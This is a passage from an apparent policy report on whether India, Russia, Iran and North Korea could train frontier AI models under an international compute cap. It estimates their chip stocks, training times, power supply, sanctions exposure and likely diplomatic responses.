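| Government's own system, on order | Indian government | 1,100 | 300 | 15,000 |
| IndiaAI pool, if it were one cluster | 15 private providers | 45,000 | 7 | 367 |
| Reliance's first batch, by its own count | Reliance | 75,000 | 4 | 220 |
| Reliance's 120 MW at Jamnagar | Reliance | 150,000 | 2 | 110 |
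| 168 MW for Meta at Jamnagar | Meta | 210,000 | 2 | 79 |
| 1 GW planned by Tata Consultancy Services | Probably OpenAI | 2,210,000 | under 1 | 8 |

Once complete, the largest cluster under Indian control could therefore match the 2025 record in under four months. If suppliers cut India off on the first day and the site then lost 5.5% of its chips every month, the worst rate estimated earlier, the run would take about two weeks longer.

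The pool is much less useful than its size suggests. Its chips belong to 15 companies and come from different makers, including Nvidia, Intel and Google, so engineers could not run them as one machine.

Even Jamnagar would fall behind in an AI race without limits. It would take about three years to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the size expected around the start of 2027. The bank cited in Goel's article forecasts 650,000 to 700,000 new GPUs for all of India over five years. If these were all GB300s in one place, they would take slightly more than 90 days to complete that run.

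### The models Indian developers have trained

Indian developers have worked at a much smaller scale than these clusters allow. In late 2026 the government presented EKA-1, a model with 26 billion weights from the Bengaluru start-up Socket AI, which trained it on 7.5 trillion tokens. If every weight worked on every token, the run took:

6 × 2.6 × 10¹⁰ × 7.5 × 10¹² ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is just over the ban threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so the draft would have prohibited a model that the Indian government helped pay for and describes as useful for mathematics, coding and secure offline work.

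Sarvam, another Bengaluru company, has trained models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights, according to Kumari's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*. If the larger model had been trained on as much text as EKA-1 with all its weights active, it would have taken about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The real figure is probably lower because the model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Even the higher estimate is close to what Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B took in 2023 and about a hundredth of the 2025 record.

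Rhodium says India's attempts to build frontier models from scratch have "run into walls", and that Chinese open models now look attractive as a starting point. Obstacles include a lack of money and experience. Indian AI start-ups raised only $1.3 billion last year. Many Indian engineers work at frontier companies abroad, but no team in India has yet shown that it can train on tens of thousands of chips at once.

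### Electricity

India uses about 1,540 TWh of electricity a year, according to Business Standard (2026). A 1 GW data centre running all year would add 0.6%, and the whole 3.9 GW pipeline a little over 2%. Total supply is ample, but it often cannot reach the places that need it. Between April and June 2026, India left more than 8,100 GWh of solar power unused, 11% of what its panels could have produced, because the grid could not carry it. That is an average of 3.7 GW, about as much as the pipeline would use, although solar power is available only by day.

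Charges and surcharges also make industrial power expensive, even though generation is cheap, and Rhodium counts 30 to 40 approvals for a typical data centre. Reliance avoids some of this by supplying Jamnagar from its own solar farms in Kutch, also in Gujarat, but it will still need storage or another source at night. For a single forbidden run, a government could solve these problems by giving the site priority. They matter more for how quickly the rest of the promised capacity is built.

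### The nuclear precedent

The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1967. China qualified because it tested one in 1964. India did not qualify, and its governments have long called the treaty discriminatory. An AI agreement that capped all training would draw the same objection, because American and Chinese companies would keep the models they had already built.

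India's nuclear programme also shows that a state can divert equipment from the purpose for which it was supplied. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their controls. Indian engineers still built a series of power reactors by adapting a Canadian power reactor design, and in 1998 India tested weapons again, knowing that sanctions would follow.

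Chips would be much harder to replace. TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) quotes a March 2026 statement in which the Indian government acknowledged that GPUs are made mainly in one country. Tata Electronics is setting up a chip factory in Gujarat, but its most advanced products will be 28-nanometre chips, many years behind the processors in AI clusters. India could survive a nuclear cut-off for decades because it could build its own reactors, but a chip cut-off would leave it with only the clusters it already had.

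The cut-off ended in 2008 on terms favourable to India. At American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against selling to states that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear sites. India separated its civilian nuclear programme from its military one, agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to international inspectors, and repeated its promise not to test. It kept its weapons and still did not sign the NPT. India wanted the deal because a uranium shortage was holding its reactors well below capacity, and the United States wanted it because it saw India as a counterweight to China.

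The United States might be less generous over AI. In the base case it sponsors the agreement with China, so India would be less useful to it as a counterweight to China, at least on this subject. China would also have a say in any exemption. Since 2016 it has blocked India from joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus.

### What Indian leaders say about limits

In September 2026, after several American AI executives had called for a slower pace, officials at India's IT ministry said they saw no need to pause. "We are not at the frontier end of it," one said in Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), adding that India had never set out mainly to build frontier models. This position is weaker than the one India took on nuclear weapons, because the officials objected to slowing their own work, and a high cap on training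 would not have slowed it.

A few days later the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN General Assembly that every nation had the right to shape its AI through "the development of its own models" (Business Standard's *Nations should shape own AI ecosystems, says EAM Jaishankar at UNGA*). In a speech on 3 December he recalled that India had long had to find ways around very strict export controls in its dealings with the United States (reported in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala). He thinks that era is over. According to Asianet Newsable's *Jaishankar Warns of Unstable Equilibrium in Global Tech Landscape* (2026), he said that nobody was still debating technology that governments keep closed and use "to build regimes". Supporters of an AI agreement are proposing very nearly this kind of government control.

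India also used the global AI summit it hosted in February 2026 to shift discussion away from catastrophic risk, the focus of the first summit, in Britain in 2023. The New Delhi declaration deals with access to AI, its uses in development and voluntary measures, and Singh and colleagues point out that it does not contain the word "safety". Ninety-two countries endorsed it, including the United States, China and Russia. Singh and colleagues take this as proof that a developing country can set the terms of such talks, though a text with no obligations is easy to sign. India has kept this position since. The BRICS group of large emerging economies met in New Delhi in September and called for access and safety without proposing any restraint on frontier development.

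Some Indian commentators want the government to go further. *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning* (MK, 2026) argues that India should propose a temporary, verifiable pause, provided it does not become a way for American and Chinese companies to protect their lead. The Indian Express' *Don't wait for consensus on AI governance* says a country that uses so many foreign models has a direct interest in making them safe. The Indian Express' *In great powers' AI race, New Delhi's place will depend on capabilities* instead treats this dependence as a reason to build more at home, noting that foreigners briefly lost access to the best American models in June 2026.

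### Ties to the United States

India has much more to lose from a rift with the United States than it did in 1974. It became a US Major Defense Partner in 2016, eight years before the UAE, and the two countries' armed forces share logistics, secure communications and satellite data. Since 2018 it has been in Country Group A:5 of the American export rules, which the UAE joined this July. Like buyers in most states, Indian companies can generally import GB300s without a licence.

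India has also joined Pax Silica, an American pact to secure the materials and factories behind AI. The United States left India out when it launched the pact in December 2025 (ETV Bharat's *US Announces New 'Pax Silica' Initiative With 8 Nations* (2025)), but India signed in February 2026, during its own summit. On 15 November it was one of ten governments that issued the San Francisco Declaration, which calls the protection of AI supply chains a "shared endeavour" and proposes working groups on security and policy (Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026)). The declaration does not limit training, but it would give the other signatories a forum for pressing India over a training run that the international agreement forbids.

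The United States has sometimes treated India more gently than other partners. In 2020 it sanctioned Turkey for buying Russian S-400 air defence missiles, but it did not sanction India for buying the same system. In August 2025, however, Trump raised tariffs on most Indian goods to 50%, half of which was a penalty for importing Russian oil. An Indian government could hope for, but not count on, an exemption from an AI agreement.

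### How India would probably respond

India will most likely join with exemptions, after holding out for a while to get them. Rhodium expects New Delhi to ask Washington for reliable access to frontier models, stable tariffs and a role in allied manufacturing. Negotiations over an agreement that controlled chips and models would be a natural place to ask. In return, India could offer a large market, sites for American data centres and the support of other developing countries that follow its lead.

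India could not hold out against an AI agreement for forty years, as it did over nuclear weapons. Under most of the proposals, a state outside the agreement would get no new chips, and without them the data centres to which Indian companies have pledged hundreds of billions of dollars would stand empty. India joined Pax Silica about two months after its launch, which may be a better guide than the NPT to how long India would take to join an AI agreement, though it gave up very little by joining Pax Silica.

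If the cap on training compute were near today's frontier, India could join without giving up any model it now plans, and would object mainly on principle. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would ban work that its government already funds, so India would probably refuse to sign without an exemption.

An exemption modelled on India's 2008 nuclear deal would open commercial sites such as Jamnagar to inspectors and leave some government sites closed. If India kept a 10 MW military data centre with 5,000 GB300s closed, the site could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than four weeks but would need more than three and a half years to reach 5 × 10²⁶. The parties could tolerate such a site under a high cap, but it would defeat the purpose of an agreement with a low one. Other governments would want the same terms. Pakistan asked for a nuclear deal like India's and did not get one, but China built it more reactors anyway.

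India is less likely to stay outside the agreement and host foreign laboratories, at least for forbidden training runs. In the base case, the American companies at Visakhapatnam and Hyderabad would have to obey their own government, and they would not risk their business for one training run in India. The Indian government does not need such runs either, because a cap on training would not affect the business it wants, which is running finished models. The head of the IndiaAI Mission says the country wants to become the "inferencing capital for the world", and the government has offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047.

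India would have much stronger reasons to stay out of an agreement if China did. It has fought a war with China, lost soldiers in a border clash in 2020, and cited the Chinese threat as one reason for its 1998 nuclear tests. No Indian government would easily accept a limit that China had refused, and the United States would again have reason to make allowances for India as a counterweight to China. India's own clusters would still be too small to compete with China's, so it would probably invite American companies to train there, and the United States might well approve.

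## Russia

Since 2022, Russian companies have had no legal way to buy advanced American chips, which is the kind of cut-off that an agreement would threaten. Russia has plenty of energy, a strong mathematical tradition and a government hostile to Western rules, so it is a good test of how much those advantages help a country without suppliers.

### What the 2022 sanctions cut off

Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and the European Union restricted sales of semiconductors and advanced computing equipment to Russia. According to RFE/RL (2025), an American-funded broadcaster, Nvidia stopped supplying the country almost immediately and AMD suspended sales. TSMC, which depends on American technology, also stopped deliveries.

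TSMC had been making the two main families of Russian-designed processors, Elbrus and Baikal. More than 300,000 finished or partly finished processors were stranded in Taiwan, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. In June 2022 Taiwan banned exports to Russia of processors that run faster than 25 megahertz, a speed that personal computers passed in the early 1990s. The Russian government looked into moving production to the Chinese manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong, but both were unwilling because they feared American sanctions.

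These losses did little direct damage to AI training, because Elbrus and Baikal are general-purpose processors and Russian developers already trained on Nvidia chips. But they closed the easiest route to a Russian AI chip. If SMIC will not make a server processor for a Russian customer, it is unlikely to make a training chip that would compete with Huawei's for the same production lines.

### What Russian factories can make

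Russia aims to make 65-nanometre chips by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC reached that generation in the mid-2000s, and the processors in today's AI clusters fit dozens of times more transistors into the same area. The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Centre, near Moscow, announced a Russian lithography machine in 2025, but it prints 350-nanometre chips, a generation from the 1990s.

In January 2026 Sber, the state-owned bank that also develops AI, paid 27 billion roubles ($356 million) for 41.9% of Element, Russia's largest electronics producer. That sum would buy about 11,500 H100s at $31,000 each, if Sber could obtain them. Several Russian companies assemble AI servers, but an executive at the software company Astra said that all of these servers use foreign GPUs (CNews' *В России за год продано серверов для ИИ на 60 миллиардов* (2026)).

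### How much compute Russia has

Sber and Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, built their best-known supercomputers before the invasion. Yandex's three machines had about 3,800 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, and Sber's Christofari Neo had about 800. An A100 does a little under a third as much arithmetic as an H100, so the four machines together equal about 1,400 H100s.

Russian companies have added to this since then, but estimates of how much differ widely. The Russian IT company T1 counts the equivalent of more than 10,000 A100s in commercial data centres and about 8,000 on companies' own premises (CNews' *«Т1»: Вычислительной инфраструктурой для ИИ обеспечена только каждая десятая организация* (2026)), together only about 5,700 H100-equivalents. A person with inside knowledge of Sber told RFE/RL that the bank alone had gathered around 9,000 GPUs since February 2022,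 but the broadcaster could not verify the figure.

The best-documented import route suggests a higher total. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai drug company, had exported 1,111 advanced Dell servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia between April and August of that year. Many of them appeared to have reached India from Malaysia. If each held eight H100-class chips, the servers would contain about 8,900 chips, equal to some 28,000 A100s, which is well above T1's figure for the whole country. T1 may have missed many machines, since their owners have good reason to hide them, or some of the servers may have held weaker chips or gone on to other countries.

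Restricted chips are openly available inside Russia, but buying them in large numbers is difficult. The cloud company Selectel lists H100s and H200s for rent, and RDW Computers advertises a server with room for four H100s. A Wall Street Journal analysis of United Nations trade data, carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, found that Russia's yearly imports of GPUs and other AI chips had fallen 84% from before the war. Trade data miss chips that smugglers mislabel, but an AI specialist in touch with colleagues in Russia also told the Journal that "the crucial problem is buying them at scale".

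Spending provides another way to estimate the total. T1 estimates that the Russian market for AI accelerators was worth 52 billion roubles in 2024 and 63 billion in 2025. At roughly 80 roubles to the dollar, the two years total $1.4 billion, enough to buy about 46,000 H100-equivalents at $31,000 each. Epoch found that smuggled chips in China sold for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, and at that markup the same money would buy 23,000 to 31,000. If the market grows in 2026 as the industry forecasts, this would rise to about 50,000 by the end of the year. But the server maker Fplus thinks the market is only a little over half as large as T1 estimates, and some of the money certainly went on weaker chips.

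The table shows what each figure would mean for a training run if all the chips worked as one cluster at 35% of their rated speed.

| Basis | H100-equivalents | Days for 10²⁵ FLOP | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sber's 9,000 GPUs, if all were A100s | 2,800 | 118 | 5,900 |
| T1's count for the whole country | 5,700 | 58 | 2,900 |
| Servers exported from India in 2024 | 8,900 | 37 | 1,860 |
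| Middle of the plausible range | 25,000 | 13 | 660 |
| High estimate from spending | 50,000 | 7 | 330 |
| 70,000 GPUs sought for 2030, if all were H100s | 70,000 | 5 | 236 |

Russia seems most likely to have 20,000 to 30,000 H100-equivalents in total, though the evidence is consistent with anything from about 6,000 to 50,000. The first range is a tenth of the yardstick site and less than 1% of the compute outside the United States and China. For comparison, State of AI's *Compute Index* lists JUPITER, a research computer in Germany, with 23,536 chips of the H100's generation. The estimate could be too low if the armed forces or security services have a large unreported cluster, but its chips would have had to come through the same intermediaries.

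A vice-president of the state telecoms company Rostelecom said Russia needed 70,000 GPUs by 2030, the figure in the last row (www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* (2025)). Even if Russia obtained them all as H100s, they would take almost eight months to match a training run from 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes an older, more ambitious plan for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s. One of those machines would use about half of the country's likely total today.

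University clusters are tiny by comparison. HSE University in Moscow expects to open one for training language models by the end of 2026, with a peak of more than 360 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, or about as much as two dozen GB300s.

### How Sber and Yandex built their models

In November 2025 Sber published GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, a mixture-of-experts model with 702 billion weights, of which about 36 billion work on each token. Sber says it trained the model from scratch, though the design closely follows that of DeepSeek's V3. If Sber also used about as much text as DeepSeek did, some 15 trillion tokens, the run took:

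6 × 3.6 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

In 38 days, Sber could have completed a training run three times as large as the ban threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues, even if its 9,000 GPUs were all A100s. A run of that size is about 150 times smaller than the largest published estimate as of 2025. Russia can therefore already break a very low cap with its existing chips and staff.

Other Russian developers start from Chinese models. Yandex began training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. T-Bank, a large private bank, also built its models on Qwen and says this saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch. The Russia Program says Sber's products are also "reportedly" Chinese models with further training. That conflicts with Sber's account of GigaChat 3. Sber published the model's weights, so researchers could check the claim by comparing them with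 DeepSeek's.

Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said in September that Russian models trail Chinese ones by about half a year, and that Chinese models trail American ones by the same amount (Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026)). He blamed the gap on computing power alone. Sber makes the leading Russian model, and Kommersant quotes no test scores from him. According to Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi*, the Kremlin has conceded that Russia cannot compete with the main American language models, but claims that Russia is one of five countries in the race.

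If Gref is right, the gap is small even though Chinese users have access to roughly a hundred times more compute, or more. The most likely explanation is that Russian developers borrow from open Chinese models. Russian customers have also turned to Chinese models, according to Kommersant, which reports that clients of the main Russian cloud platforms multiplied their use of foreign models in 2026 and that most of the demand moved to Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

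Observers disagree about the strength of Russia's AI sector. Firstpost's *Russia's uncomfortable advantage in the age of sanctions* treats Sber's large 2025 AI conference as evidence that sanctions failed to marginalize the country. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, calls GigaChat a niche product, mainly for the state sector, and blames Russia's weakness in AI on poor property rights and courts more than on sanctions. He points out that Nebius, which Yandex's founder set up in the Netherlands, won a multi-billion-dollar contract with Microsoft that no company based in Russia could have got. They could both be right, since Russia trains respectable models for its own use, but neither argument is a reason to think it could train one at the frontier.

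### Electricity, drones and money

The Russia Program puts the grid connections of Russian data centres at 2.6 GW in April 2024, about 1% of the country's generating capacity. Notizie.it gives 1.8 GW for Russia and 50.4 GW for the United States. The 2.6 GW figure probably includes registered cryptocurrency mines. A 200 MW training site would hardly affect Russia's national power supply.

Finding 200 MW in one suitable place is much harder. About 80% of Russia's data centres are in Moscow and St Petersburg, where the grids are close to their limits and finding land for a 60 MW site can take developers three years. The Moscow region will probably add only 66 MW of the 199 MW of data centres due in 2026. Siberia and the Urals have spare power, but their network connections are slower and trained technicians are scarce.

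Vladimir Putin wants companies to build data centres next to existing power stations through public-private partnerships (Vedomosti). He has also ordered large and small nuclear plants for AI, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). A data centre next to a working plant could have power within a year or two, whereas new reactors would come too late to matter this decade.

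In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex sites that held roughly 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). On the lower estimate of national capacity, that is about 200 MW, the same as the yardstick site. Full repairs could take six months, and Yandex permanently lost 3% of the affected cloud customers' data. Building underground would protect a site but raise its construction costs by about 40%.

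Fplus estimates that the state accounts for 50 to 60% of AI server purchases, so a tighter budget reduces demand for chips. A study cited by Xpert.Digital, a German business site, found that developers had halted 38 data-centre projects worth 168.6 billion roubles within three years. CNews reports that the average cost of installing a leading language model in Russia nearly tripled between 2025 and the summer of 2026, to 38.8 million roubles.

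Russia could pay for a large cluster if its leaders made it a high enough priority. The 100,000 GB300s for the yardstick site cost about $8 billion, or 640 billion roubles, which is ten times Russia's total spending on accelerators in 2025. At smugglers' prices they would cost 1 to 1.3 trillion roubles. By comparison, the government planned to spend about 13 trillion roubles on defence in 2026, and Sber made a profit of about 1.6 trillion in 2024. It is more doubtful that anyone could deliver that many chips at any price, since the Indian servers contained less than a tenth as many.

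### What Moscow wants from its partners

At Sber's AI conference on 26 November 2026, Putin proposed extending the national AI strategy to 2036 and said Russia was betting on "sovereign" foundation models. He warned against a repeat of the moment when "a 'button' is pressed on us and everything stops working altogether" (TASS's *IN BRIEF*). He also said AI would become a public good that nobody could monopolise and that trying to block technologies was impossible. A government that thinks this way would see an American and Chinese cap on training as another attempt by foreign powers to cut off its technology.

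Russia looks mainly to China for help with AI. At the end of 2024 Putin told the government and Sber to deepen AI cooperation with China, and he and Xi have since issued a declaration on the subject. A few weeks before Putin's order, Russia had announced an AI alliance with partners from the BRICS countries. Its official cooperation with India takes place largely in such forums. None of these documents requires a partner to supply chips.

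An agreement would have less leverage over Russia than over any of the states discussed so far. Refusing to sell it chips would change little in law, since suppliers already refuse. The draft treaty's next steps include an appeal to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Its last resort is force, which here would mean attacking the country with the world's largest nuclear arsenal. Russia might still join for something it cannot get now, such as an end to the chip sanctions. It might also prefer to sign and then cheat, because inspectors would have to search the largest country on earth for a hidden cluster.

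### Training alone

Without new chips, Russia could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP within days and could probably reach 10²⁵ within a few months, on Sber's machines if they include enough H100s. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 22 months on 25,000 H100-equivalents, the middle estimate of the country's total. The government would have to stop all other AI work, gather every chip from Sber, Yandex, banks, shops and universities into one cluster, and make A100s, H100s and newer chips run in sync.

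Hardware failures would greatly lengthen such a long run or prevent it from finishing. If the cluster lost 2% of its chips each month with nothing repaired, IBM's low rate from the failure studies, the run would take about 29 months. At IBM's high rate of 5%, it would never finish, because the shrinking cluster would do only nine-tenths of the required arithmetic before the last chip failed. Smuggled replacements would help. Russian operators have worked without manufacturers' support for years, and Kommersant notes that one breakdown can mean replacing a whole server, so companies buy spare machines or accept the loss.

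During a run of 22 months or more, other governments would probably notice that Russia's largest companies had lost their chips.

### Training with Chinese help

Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, said in May that the company wanted Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips for GigaChat, according to Expansión's *Huawei voltea a Rusia para ser el socio tecnológico de China* (2026). The version suited to training was due to ship only in the last quarter of 2026, and Chinese customers already want more chips than Huawei can make. Systems with Chinese GPUs may go on sale in Russia in 2027, but people in the industry do not expect them to replace Nvidia's on a large scale (Vedomosti's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026)). An executive at T1 told CNews that companies would in effect have to rewrite their code to use these systems.

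If Russia received 5% of the training-version chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, it would have 16,000 chips, equivalent to about 8,000 H100s. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than five and a half years on them. For Russia to host a frontier-scale run, the Chinese government would have to give it priority over Chinese developers, which is hard to imagine before Huawei's output grows several-fold.

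In the base case, China is a party to the agreement and sends Russia nothing. The end of Chinese AI progress might hurt Russia even more than the loss of Chinese chips. If Russian models stay close to the frontier by borrowing from Chinese ones, they would stop improving soon after Chinese developers stopped publishing stronger models, and Sber and Yandex would have to find the next advances themselves. They would have fewer people to do so, because an estimated 50,000 to 70,000 IT workers had already left Russia in the first weeks of the war (Fortune, 2022).

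### Renting chips abroad

A Russian developer could rent hardware abroad, as Chinese companies did in Johor, instead of smuggling it. The American rule of November 2026 also applies to Russian customers, but a customer that stayed just under its limit of about 760 H100s could still exceed a very low cap. India would be an obvious place to rent because it has tens of thousands of idle chips and is on good terms with Moscow. However, an Indian provider would risk its own supply of Nvidia chips by taking on a large Russian tenant, and a company cut off from Western banks would have difficulty paying it.

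No Russian company is publicly known to have trained a large model on rented foreign chips. If one did so while an agreement was in force, monitoring of clusters in party states would probably detect a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP but could miss one of 10²⁴ FLOP, especially if the developer used a front company in a third country.

Russia's best option for renting compute would be China, if China also stayed outside the agreement. The equivalent of 250,000 H100s is about 5% of the compute that Chinese users can access, so Beijing could lend Russia a frontier-scale cluster more easily than it could build one there. The engineers could work from Moscow, and the chips would need no Russian electricity and be out of reach of Ukrainian drones. But Beijing could end the training run at any moment, and Putin says Russia must never again accept that kind of dependence.

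## Iran and North Korea

Iran and North Korea have been under sanctions for much longer than Russia, and both have defied international rules on weapons, so they are the states most likely to ignore an agreement. They also have fewer resources for training than Russia. Neither has a known cluster near frontier scale, and the war of 2026 has left Iran short of electricity and exposed to further attack. But North Korea's hackers stole more than $6 billion in one day in October 2026, almost enough to buy the chips for the 200 MW yardstick site at the maker's price.

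### Iran's plans and chips

Iranian President Ebrahim Raisi ordered a national AI centre in December 2023, according to the security analysis company Recorded Future. Seven months later the government created a National AI Organisation under the presidency. The government wants Iran to be among the world's top ten AI countries by 2032, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches AI bid to close massive tech gap*. Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science, claims that the country already ranks 12th to 14th in "AI knowledge creation", according to state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran ranks among world's top 14 nations in AI knowledge creation* (2026). The phrase seems to mean research output, which can be produced with few chips.

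Much less is known about the hardware. Afshin announced a plan for Iran's first GPU data centre, but Data Center Dynamics noted that it was unclear which GPUs the country could get under sanctions. His office later spent a large part of a year's resources on GPUs and connected 12 universities and nearly 20 companies to an AI platform, according to *VP: Robust AI infrastructure put in place in Iran*, published by the government's CISTC. In August 2025 he promised a "GPU farm" by October and said the equipment was ready, according to ANA's *VP: Iran to Launch GPU Farm by October* (2025). Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) describes a platform developed with Sharif University of Technology and meant to keep working when the internet is down. Its full release was due by March 2026, when Iran was at war.

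Nobody has published a reliable count of Iran's AI chips, but its spending allows a rough estimate. In early 2025 the government allocated $115.6 million to AI research, of which $100 million was loans. If Iran spent the full amount on chips at the smugglers' prices seen in China, $46,500 to $62,000 per H100-equivalent, it would get 1,900 to 2,500 H100-equivalents. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks but would need at least 18 years to match the largest published training run of 2025. Much of the money probably went to other things, though the armed forces may have bought chips from their own budget.

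### Iran's electricity and the war

Iran generated roughly 350 TWh a year before the war, so a 200 MW site would have used about half a percent of its electricity. But the grid was already failing to meet demand in the summer of 2023, when the shortfall peaked at 12 GW, according to US figures in Libnanews' *Iran: Why Gas Not Enough to Avoid Cuts*. That is sixty times what the site would need. Gas produced 85% of Iran's electricity in 2022, and in winter power stations compete with household heating for gas.

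In March, American and Israeli strikes damaged the South Pars gas field, and Iran has struggled to restore its processing capacity, according to The National's *Iran's President works in dimly lit office as power cuts imposed* (2026). The state electricity company began rolling power cuts on 22 November. The Straits Times' *Iran to ration electricity as war hits energy network* reports a planned schedule of two hours every two days, or up to two hours a day in some areas. Libnanews notes that no published figure separates the war's effect from that of older shortages.

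These cuts would slow a training run but not prevent it. On the heaviest schedule, a 66-day run would take about 72 days, plus the time to restart after each cut. The government could also exempt the site or give it generators.

Before the war, Iran could also have afforded the chips. It earned more than $40 billion a year from oil exports, and 100,000 GB300s at smugglers' prices would have cost about a third of that. The US Navy is now blockading Iran, and since August the Treasury has run a campaign to isolate it financially, according to Israel National News' *Iran imposes nationwide power cuts as president urges electricity conservation*. Trump said in late November that he was leaning towards resuming major military operations in 2027 unless negotiations produced an agreement. A large data centre would be an obvious target, and Iran's own strikes on Gulf data centres would weaken any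 claim that such sites are off limits. The Middle East Institute thinks Iran carried out those strikes to frighten investors.

### What North Korea has trained

North Korean AI research dates back to at least 1998, with Eunbyul, a program that plays Go. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (Kim, 2024) surveys the work since then. According to The Star's *North Korea's AI development raises concerns* (2024), researchers have worked on the response to Covid-19, nuclear reactor safety, surveillance and war games. They have also kept up contacts abroad, although a 2016 UN Security Council resolution prohibits scientific and technical cooperation with the country. *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), published by 38 North, the Stimson Center's website on North Korea, examines these ties. The director of the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University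 has said that sanctions are a significant obstacle to such cooperation, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

In November 2026 state television showed Fountain of Wisdom, a chatbot from the same university. It answers questions on science and technology in Korean and English, and a separate module rejects other topics. According to Chip.pl's *To nie Claude, a Kim. Korea Północna ma własny ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 38 North, the developers probably started from an open model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Some of these models run on an ordinary computer. The official description, "our style generative AI model" (Morales, *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot*, 2026), would also fit an adapted open model.

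North Korea gets some chips from abroad. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) reports that the state wants them for hacking and AI development. In *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, the South Korean political scientist Kim Sang-bae says the armed forces reportedly use older server GPUs, consumer graphics cards and mobile processors for tasks such as analysing reconnaissance images. He thinks the country lacks the chips, data and electricity to develop a cutting-edge model.

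### What 200 megawatts would mean for North Korea

North Korea generated 25.3 TWh of electricity in 2024, 4.2% of the South's output, according to a South Korean estimate reported by The Korea Times (2026). A 200 MW site running all year would use 1.75 TWh, about 7% of the North's total. The true share could be much larger, because some outside estimates of the North's generation are far lower. For 2020, South Korea's statistics agency estimated 23.9 TWh, while the Nautilus Institute, an American research group, estimated only 14 TWh, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Energy Sector* (2023). If generation were still 14 TWh, the site would use an eighth of the country's electricity.

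North Korea's grid also loses 18.3% of its electricity in transmission, according to CIA figures cited in NK Insider's *2026: In a world hungrier than ever for electricity*. The same figures give an installed capacity of 8.4 GW, but the annual output of 25.3 TWh averages only 2.9 GW, about a third of that. About 60% of the capacity is hydroelectric and 40% coal, according to 38 North's *Beyond Pyongyang* (2026). Rivers run low in the dry winter, when a cluster would have to rely on coal.

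Household demand would barely affect the decision, because the state already gives households very little electricity. Ishimaru and Kang (2026), reporting for the Japanese news agency Asiapress, found that even some provincial capitals got three hours of power a day. The government was sending electricity to industry and, from September 2025, to the railways. A cluster on the provincial schedule would take a year and a half to finish a 66-day training run, so the leadership would have to put it ahead of industry or the railways. It could do that for a 200 MW cluster, but a gigawatt site would use more than a third of the country's supply.

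### Stolen money

North Korea's recorded exports were about $360 million in 2024, by a South Korean estimate. Buying 100,000 GB300s at the maker's price would cost about $8 billion, more than twenty times that. The country earns far more from theft. Its hackers stole at least $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, bringing their total to $6.75 billion (Payment Expert, *North Korea-linked hackers stole $2bn in crypto in 2025*, 2025). Most of the 2025 money came from one attack on the exchange Bybit, which began with a software developer's laptop at another company (Gerut, *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year*, 2026).

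On 29 October 2026 North Korean hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, nearly as much as in all their earlier thefts combined. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that companies such as Tether and Circle, which issue tokens tied to the dollar, helped freeze close to $3 billion within a day. Such tokens are easier to recover than cash. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announces a forfeiture action, and Circle has agreed to issue the US government replacements for more than $1.1 billion of the stolen tokens if a court approves the forfeiture.

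That leaves about $3.3 billion, which the thieves are still laundering. The analytics firm Elliptic finds about $2.35 billion in wallets linked to the theft, according to Gulf News' *US moves to recover $1.1 billion stolen in Binance hack*. If this excludes the frozen money, roughly $1 billion has already left those wallets. In a separate campaign, hackers used deepfake videos and fake online meetings to steal more than $400 million in 18 months, according to The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026).

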